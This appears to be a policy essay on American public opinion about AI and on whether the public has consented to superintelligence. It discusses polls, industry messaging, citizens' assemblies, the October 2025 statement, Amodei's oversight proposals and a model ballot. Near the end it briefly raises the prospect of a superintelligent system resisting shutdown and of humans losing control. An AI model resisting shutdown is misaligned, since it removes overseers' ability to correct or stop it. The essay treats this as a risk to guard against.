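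Quinnipiac's poll included an option to slow AI down, and the share who wanted to stop it was 28 points lower than the share who would press the Blue Rose button. Many of those who would press the button may therefore prefer to slow AI down but choose to stop it if the only alternative is the current pace. Questions about superintelligence or a particular law also produce high figures. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. None of these numbers alone measures the share of Americans who want AI stopped, but they all suggest that very few want it to go faster.

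### Whether the industry frightened people itself

Some commentators blame the developers' own warnings for the backlash against AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* describes a dispute in August 2026 between Amodei and the investor Gavin Baker, who argued that Amodei's warnings had fed the backlash and that he should speak more positively for his industry. The economist Paul Krugman, as summarised by Lichtenberg, thinks AI leaders predicted mass job losses partly to impress investors and hurry businesses into buying, and realised too late that the public was listening. Fortune (2026) adds that by repeatedly associating itself with safety, Anthropic implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe.

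The timing gives this explanation only mixed support. The big rise in worry that Pew recorded came in the months when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction. But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in those months, and many may have become worried after seeing what it could do.

The effects of later warnings are easier to separate from those of other events. In late May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Two weeks later, Pew found that 50% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, down one point from the year before. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee warned that AI could end humanity, and Axios reported that the warning had received 142 million views on X alone. A Quinnipiac poll later that month found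 that expectations of harm from AI in daily life had changed little since March.

A warning about extinction might frighten people without changing what they expect from AI in daily life. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and the warnings are a plausible source of that worry. Amodei's job prediction may also have had more effect on young people, because it was about entry-level jobs. Their concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, although a difficult job market could also explain the rise. *AI and the Future of Work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) found that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with the prediction when a pollster read it to them, but they didn't necessarily get the idea from Amodei.

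### Distrust of the companies

Amodei replied to Baker that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He said that most people would consider a promise to cure cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) also reports his argument that honesty about risks damages public trust no more than ignoring them, and may damage it less. Amodei has an interest in this answer because it clears him of Baker's charge, but he also accepted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

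Distrust is widespread. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Blue Rose's March survey, 56% distrusted leaders in government and technology who said AI would create economic gains for everyone. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), says many Americans doubt they will be among those who benefit, because of their experience with technology over the last 20 years.

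But distrust may be a result of disliking AI as well as a cause, as it seems to have been with genetically modified food. Krugman points out that 71% of Americans thought in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and that most of this goodwill had disappeared by 2022, before the AI boom. Some of the distrust must therefore have come from social media and other products.

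People also believe some of what the industry tells them, including its promises of economic growth and its predictions of job losses. But they doubt its reassurances. In the March survey, 67% distrusted leaders who said AI would not cause widespread job losses. Distrust is therefore a better explanation for why reassurance fails than for why people were worried in the first place.

### Costs people already feel

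Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* argues that the burdens AI places on other people are growing faster than the industry can deal with them. The most visible of these are data centres, large buildings full of computers that run AI models and use a great deal of electricity. About three-quarters of US adults oppose having a very large data centre near their home, according to a Gallup poll cited by Wilkins (2026) in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*. Axios reported that companies cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 as communities resisted them.

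The investor Mark Cuban thinks the fight over data centres "has nothing to do with data centers" and that they have become a proxy for hatred of AI and the wealth it concentrates. Some evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Climate Power (2026), a campaign group that studied opinion on data centres, found that Americans who expected harm outnumbered those who expected benefit by 20 points for their electricity bill, 43 points for jobs in their community and 50 points for data privacy. If electricity prices were the main complaint, the first gap would probably be the largest. But people who live beside a noisy building site could oppose it without hating AI.

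Direct experience of AI's harms can't easily explain the rise in concern in 2023, when few Americans had lost work to a chatbot or had a dispute about a data centre nearby. It could explain more of the recent rise among young people. In an August 2026 survey that Berkowitz mentions, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Respondents may not know why an employer let someone go, so the survey is better evidence of what young people believe than of how many jobs have been lost to AI.

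### Dislike of the future on offer

Perhaps people understand the promise well enough and don't want it. The best evidence for this is their rejection of a world without work, but someone who rejects it may value their job for its own sake or suspect that they would end up poor. If they reject it because they fear poverty, their answer is evidence of distrust instead, because they doubt that anyone would share the gains with them.

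In Ramamurti's survey, most groups preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income (a regular payment that doesn't depend on work) as the way for the government to support people if AI takes their jobs. Both would provide money, so the preference suggests that people want the work too, though some may think a job is harder for a future government to take away. In Blue Rose's March survey, 54% wanted the government to create "good-paying jobs" and 17% preferred direct payments, although the words "good-paying" probably increased support for the first option.

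People do like one part of the vision, sharing the wealth. Ramamurti reports that a plurality wanted every citizen to own an equal share of robots and AI systems. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, July 2026) reports majority support for making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. These findings fit better with people wanting some control over a future with powerful AI, and a useful place in it, than with people objecting to any such future.

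If dislike of the promised future is an important cause, Amodei's remedy will only partly work. A cure for cancer would probably win over many people who doubt that AI can produce one. But delivering a world without work won't win over people who want to keep working.

### Advertising and offers to local communities

In July 2026, Meta ran a 60-second advert with the message that the future is for everyone. Anthropic ran one about finding hope in hard questions, which at least acknowledged that people had doubts. Less than a month later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not win back trust. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) mocked executives who still believed cheerful messages would be enough.

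No one seems to have published a measure of what these adverts achieved. Quinnipiac's figures barely changed between March and September, but both the adverts and the September warnings fell in that period, so the two could have cancelled out or neither could have mattered. The companies presumably track opinion privately, as Monsanto did.

Cuban recommends that AI companies stop hiring celebrities, go to the towns they will disrupt, ask what people need and spend the money on that instead. It isn't clear whether local offers, such as those Meta has already made, change opinion. Offers of money seem to have increased support for a nuclear waste site in Gyeongju but reduced it in Wolfenschiessen. The record for cancelled data centres dates from before Meta's commitments of August 2026, so it isn't evidence of whether they worked. Even generous offers to towns near data centres would do little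 for an office worker in another state who expects AI to take her job.

### Experiments with different accounts of AI

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other events at the time. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after giving them several pages to read. Most of the 815 people in the analysis read neutral explanations, some of which described AI in human terms, for example as "thinking". Describing AI this way made little or no difference to their views.

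Another 97 people read a "doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers used Bayes factors to judge whether it had changed their views:

Bayes factor = (probability of the data if views changed) / (probability of the data if they did not)

A Bayes factor of 37 means the data are 37 times more likely if the text changed people's views than if it didn't. Someone who initially thought an effect was 50% likely should then put its probability at 37/38, or about 97%.

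Readers almost certainly became more negative about AI's overall impact on society, with the evidence favouring a change by about 147,000 to 1. The evidence also favoured a fall in their confidence that testing can make AI safe, by about 37 to 1. This second result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and people might have given gloomier answers to the later ones anyway. The evidence favoured no change in readers' views on whether AI will replace human workers, by about 7 to 1. It was inconclusive about whether their views changed on humans losing control of AI, which is surprising because the text was about catastrophe.

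Warnings can therefore make people think worse of AI within an hour, which supports Baker's side of the argument. But the researchers did not test how long the effect lasted, and participants read the articles much more closely than people usually read a post on X. The packet also focused on catastrophe, so the experiment doesn't test Krugman's claim about predictions of job losses.

Tests of hopeful messages are much scarcer. Hou and colleagues had no optimistic packet. In experiments with 10,800 people published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used headlines about AI's benefits, about catastrophe, and about present harms such as bias. They found that talk of catastrophe doesn't distract people from present harms, but they did not set out to test whether a hopeful account makes people more willing to accept AI. Blue Rose has tested more than a thousand political videos on various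 subjects. Those with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than the others did, but that result measures votes rather than opinions of AI.

The closest evidence still comes from the experiments on nuclear power, gas and food preservatives, in which warnings had larger effects than praise. Researchers could easily run a similar test with Amodei's hopeful essay and its sequel.

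### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All four explanations could be partly true, but each predicts a different result in the right comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' warnings | Give randomly chosen people a developer's warning or a neutral text, and poll them again a month later | Those who read the warning are still more hostile |
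| Distrust of companies | Present the same promise as coming from a company or from an independent body that people trust | Support is higher when the promise comes from the independent body |
| Costs already felt | Poll towns before and after a data centre opens, along with similar towns that have none | Opinion of AI falls further where one opens |
| Dislike of the promised future | Ask people to assume that the promise is kept and their income is secure | Most still reject it |

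Testing whether people dislike the promised future itself would be easiest, because Blue Rose has already asked most of the question. It could ask again about a world without work, this time telling half the respondents that the law would guarantee them their present income for life. If 60% of that half still rejected such a world, fear of poverty would explain few of the objections. If only 30% did, much of the apparent rejection of the developers' vision would be doubt that ordinary people will be paid their share.

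## What vague promises mean for consent to AI

Polls measure how people feel about AI, which leaves open whether they have agreed to anything. The argument that the public has not consented to superintelligence, whatever the polls find, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People consent to a proposal only if they know what it is, understand its risks and could refuse it.
2. Developers describe the future they are working towards too indefinitely for anyone to know what agreeing to it would mean.
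3. The public has no procedure for refusing it.
4. So people who use AI products, or feel hopeful about them, have not thereby consented to the building of superintelligence.

The conclusion requires only one of premises 2 and 3 to be true, because consent fails if any of its conditions is unmet. Someone who thinks developers have been clear can still accept the conclusion because nobody has asked the public. Even if a government held a referendum, vagueness would still be a problem, because voters would have to guess what a yes vote allowed.

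Premise 2 is truer of some promises than of others. Amodei's predictions about cancer are fairly definite, while most developers say little about who will have an income. But a person who wants the cures still hasn't learned what companies would build to get them. Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" (reprinted in thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). The institute's press release has "most cognitive tasks" instead (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A system that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but negotiated badly might meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

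Premise 3 is roughly right about the United States. The main arrangements there are a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 and a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and paying for. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that the public had no vote on the accord and that no public regulator backs the standards body. People can refuse parts of the project, such as by blocking a data centre in their town or cancelling a subscription, but an AI company can build elsewhere and keep its other customers.

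A worker in Colombia, quoted in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), was pleased that AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Today's chatbots can already do that. If the worker has a subscription, it may help to pay for more powerful systems, but paying a company for one thing doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does with the money.

### Objections

A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever won public agreement in advance. Probably none of those did. This shows that introducing a technology without consent is not always wrong, but not that anyone consented. The severity of the worst outcome also matters. A town could watch its neighbour install electric light before deciding, and a faulty boiler killed only the people near it, whereas Musk puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–20%. Someone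 who thinks AI is about as dangerous as the telephone should find the commenter's objection persuasive, so much of this dispute is about the size of the risk.

Another objection is that citizens usually consent through the governments they elect, so a government that lets companies build AI has consented for them. This objection would be stronger if a legislature had voted on whether to allow it. When Congress voted on the Price-Anderson Act, an estimate of the worst nuclear accident was publicly available. It has held no comparable vote on superintelligence. The European Parliament approved a law in 2024 that puts duties on the makers of the most capable models, but it was deciding how to regulate those models rather than whether companies should build them.

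A government's silence is also weak evidence of agreement. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If he's right, legislators may not have got round to the subject. That could change, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one professor who thinks voters were showing their unhappiness about AI, and another who expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. If an elected Congress passed a law on superintelligence, it would supply much of the missing consent for Americans, but it could not consent for Kenyans or Indians, who would also live with the results.

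Nobody knows what powerful AI will do, so developers can't honestly make precise promises about outcomes. But they can be precise about their own conduct, such as what they will build next, who may inspect it and how much of their profit they will share. Similarly, a surgeon who can't promise that a patient will walk again can still say which operation she will perform, how often it has failed and what would make her stop.

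Anthropic's benefit report partly does this. It defines success under headings such as "AI's benefits are shared by everyone", and the company says it will publish a report every year. The foreword includes concrete results, such as security workers using Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. But a large company can nearly always find some good results at the end of a year. Readers would learn more if Anthropic said in advance what figure would count as failure.

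The most troubling objection is that a more vivid vision might persuade people better without informing them better. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, remembers hearing colleagues say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let them build it. Someone with that aim would welcome more detail. Zuckerberg's tutor with a PhD in every subject is much easier to picture than Altman's old proposal for a 2.5% tax on company value, but voters can learn who would pay only from the tax proposal. And since praise of nuclear power made people see slightly less risk in it, a vivid account of AI's benefits could make people overlook its risks more than a vague one would.

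Putting the risks in the same document as the benefits should help. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) does this near the start. One paragraph says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and the next lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. But the passage gives a timeframe for the cures without saying how likely the dangers are. The objection therefore holds against anyone who thinks better visions would be enough. Detail helps consent when it gives people something to object to and their objection could change what happens.

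### AI as an experiment that people can stop

If nobody can say what a technology will do, people might still agree to try it on terms that let them stop. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats new technologies as social experiments, because some of their effects become known only once people use them. It starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time people know them, they have come to depend on it. Consent has the same difficulty, since people know too little when they are asked early and can't easily refuse if they are asked after they have come to depend on the technology.

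Van de Poel doesn't think we should ask each person for informed consent. That would give everyone a veto, and it would require finding all the people affected and telling them about risks that may still be unknown. An engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger suggests that a group with similar interests could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that each member would still have a veto if the group had to be unanimous, and that a majority decision may not be informed consent.

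He proposes sixteen conditions instead, adapted from the rules for medical experiments. The table applies six of them to AI.

| Condition | A chatbot today | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| People can adapt or stop the experiment | The company can withdraw a model | Only if people keep control of it |
| Its scale grows in deliberate steps | Partly, though a release can reach millions at once | Depends on how fast AI improves itself |
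| Those affected are informed | Partly | Poorly on incomes and power, and some risks are unknown |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | In some places, through general AI laws | No |
| Those affected can withdraw | Users can, but their employer may not let them | Probably not |
| Harm is reversible or compensated | Often | Not if the harm is extinction |

Van de Poel regards each of these six conditions as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. Someone who expects AI to save millions of lives could therefore argue that this benefit outweighs the lack of a right to withdraw. But superintelligence meets most of the conditions poorly, and it's difficult to see why the lack of a right to withdraw should excuse a lack of approval as well.

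Under the framework, a developer only has to show that it is reasonable to expect some social benefit, because van de Poel thinks nobody can properly balance risks and benefits that are still largely unknown. This better answers the worry about dishonest precision, because a company that can't say what its technology will do can admit that, as long as other people are able to stop it.

However, learning by trial and error may be unusually ill-suited to superintelligence, because it depends on people surviving the errors. They would have to stop the experiment before building a system that could resist being shut down, and nobody knows exactly when they would reach that point.

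### What AI companies have asked the public

Several companies have invited the public to comment on AI. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, reviews the main attempts. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment on its virtual reality platform. It later ran two smaller forums on generative AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, collected principles for an AI from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

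That is a good result, but it didn't change who writes the principles. A small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in more detail. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. That figure is less impressive if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, because random rankings would then have agreed half the time.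 People and the model disagreed mostly about political, sexual and graphic content, and about criticism of pseudoscience.

OpenAI staff then accepted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the document. They didn't show the final proposals to the participants. The company admits that such an automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy". The process was a reasonable way to improve a product, but the participants could not refuse anything.

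In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears, and nearly 81,000 people took part in a week. Anthropic explains that Claude asked the questions and software built on Claude sorted the answers. Feedbagel's *Survey of 81,000 Claude AI Users Reveals Hopes and Concerns* quotes the reason for the project, that a vision of "AI going well" based on people's own aspirations was largely missing. These interviews could help to write one. But people who avoid AI because they object to it don't have Claude accounts, and a vision that left them out would be a poor basis for consent. In all of these exercises the company chose the subject, which was never whether to build superintelligence. Only 15% of Americans told Anthropic they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

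Landemore proposes a much larger process, in which AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should be for and what it should never do. People would then correct the resulting draft in online discussions, and national citizens' assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could later amend or replace it. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. That comparison helps only if there is time to correct the draft before a decision that may be irreversible, such as building superintelligence.

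She also cites an analysis in which *The Economist* compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A model that summarised humanity's answers might shift them towards the values in its own. Landemore's case for the plan is partly that people are moved by "a positive story they had a hand in writing". That may well be true, but critics of vivid visions worry about this effect. Helping to write the story protects people from it only if they can also write that they don't want the technology.

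Citizens have already done some of this work without a company in charge. In November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva brought together 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. They are advisory, so policymakers can ignore them, just as British ministers could ignore the results of the GM Nation? debate.

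### The October 2025 statement

The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on development until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October. At present companies continue unless someone stops them, so they benefit when the public stays silent. The statement's great merit as a way to get consent is that companies would have to wait for public approval.

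It does not specify who would judge whether there was scientific consensus and public buy-in, how much support would be enough, or what the public must know. "Buy-in" could therefore mean acceptance without understanding. It is unclear whether the condition would be met if an advertising campaign raised support for superintelligence to 70%. In its press release, the institute seems to treat buy-in and consent as interchangeable, since it complains that companies lack "broad public consent".

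The release also shows how easily advocates on either side can read too much into a poll. The institute found that 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% would include anyone who had no opinion or wanted only mild regulation.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement couldn't be put into practice without a global authority, which might be worse than the danger. He also asked how research could continue if nobody may build such a system until others agree it is safe. In the exchange that thezvi reports, the writer Scott Alexander answered that people can declare a shared aim before they have a plan. Tegmark added that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Those replies defend the statement as a declaration,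 but they don't provide a procedure, and the public can't give or withhold buy-in until someone decides how to ask people and count their answers.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a procedure for American law. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a leading model or use one internally, and would publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a model's release or training if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". A much more capable model could not help build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that wait. Another rule would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

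Officials would therefore decide, using the companies' assessments, their own tests and the evaluators' findings. Voters would hear about serious incidents, but Stanton reports that key sensitive information would go to evaluators or regulators. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one. The Atomic Energy Commission also had good reasons for some of its secrets, but it used the same habits of secrecy to keep its 1965 accident study from the public.

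Much depends on how independent the evaluators are. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised a September version of the plan, in which companies would admit evaluators voluntarily. He pointed out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, since they would work beside much richer colleagues and might soon want jobs like theirs. The November plan answers the first complaint by making access compulsory, and Amodei now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. But the plan doesn't remove the temptation for evaluators to join the companies they evaluate.

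The regulator may have mixed motives too, which could make it slow to find a risk unacceptable. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the AI companies, but Austin quotes one of its officials as saying that "we need to win this SI race absolutely" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI).

The waiting period would add only a little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Congress has seldom passed a major law in two months, and a citizens' assembly would barely have finished its introductory sessions. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers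 a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first.

A larger gap is that the plan deals with danger, but people may also object to a technology that works safely. Its tests cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. Most Americans tell pollsters they don't want a world without work. Yet if a model passed every test and could do nearly every office job, an agency that found no unacceptable risk would have no obvious ground for blocking it. If Congress passed the plan, Americans would have consented through their representatives to a way of screening AI. That would be a real gain, but they still wouldn't have agreed to the future that the screened AI is supposed to bring.

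In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose letting a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments decide the pace. They argue that evaluators a company brings in can't reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government, but an assembly that represented all of humanity might. The table compares the three proposals.

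| Proposal | Who would decide | On what information | What they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Scientists and the public, by unspecified means | A scientific consensus on safety | Superintelligence altogether |
| Amodei's plan | Government agencies under a law | Risk assessments, tests and evaluators' findings | A particular model, or a faster pace |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Citizens chosen to represent humanity | Reports from evaluators inside the companies | A faster pace |

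The statement would let the public refuse the most, but it gives the least detail about how they could do so. Amodei's plan gives more detail but would let the public refuse less. A legislature could combine the two by adopting his testing system and banning anyone from training a superintelligence until voters or their representatives have approved a specific proposal.

### One promise rewritten as a proposal

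Such a proposal would have to be much more exact than the promises developers have made. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could "create a world of abundance and empowerment". Nobody can vote against abundance. A version that a country could accept or refuse might read as follows, with invented figures and with letters for the estimates that independent assessors would have to supply:

> From January 2028, companies may train AI systems in this country that outperform human experts at nearly all mental work. Each company must pay 2.5% of its value every year into a public fund, which will divide the money equally among all adults. The fund must pay every adult at least $1,000 in 2032. If it pays less, or if the median household's income after inflation is lower in 2032 than in 2027, permission to train and run these systems ends in June 2033 unless voters renew it. Independent assessors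 estimate that between A and B million people will lose their jobs by 2032. They put the chance of an accident or attack that kills more than a million people between C% and D%, and cannot reliably narrow that range. If voters refuse, existing AI products stay legal, but companies may not train the more capable systems here, and some medical treatments may arrive later.

This is less inspiring than the original, but people could argue about it. An office worker might decide that $1,000 is a poor exchange for her salary. An economist could work out what the payment requires. In a country with 270 million adults, it would cost:

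270 million × $1,000 = $270 billion a year

At 2.5%, the companies would have to be worth $10.8 trillion ($270 billion / 0.025). Voters who thought that unlikely would know before the vote that the promise was weak.

The company that wants permission shouldn't write the ballot text. A citizens' assembly could decide the size of the payment and what would count as failure, since those depend on what people value, and leave the estimates of danger to the assessors. Some of those estimates would be very uncertain, as the odds of a reactor accident were in 1957. The ballot could include that uncertainty, and voters could reasonably refuse for that reason alone.

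A national vote would also bind only one country. Austria could keep its reactor closed but not the ones across its borders, and a country that refused superintelligence might still suffer from one that a foreign company built. Voters would need to know whether other governments had agreed to the same limits. If not, some people might vote yes for fear of falling behind, which would make their choice less free than it appeared.

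The clause that ends permission in 2033 is the hardest to write honestly, because it protects people only if they can still shut the systems down in 2033. If the assessors were not confident that people could, the ballot would need a warning that a yes vote might be permanent.
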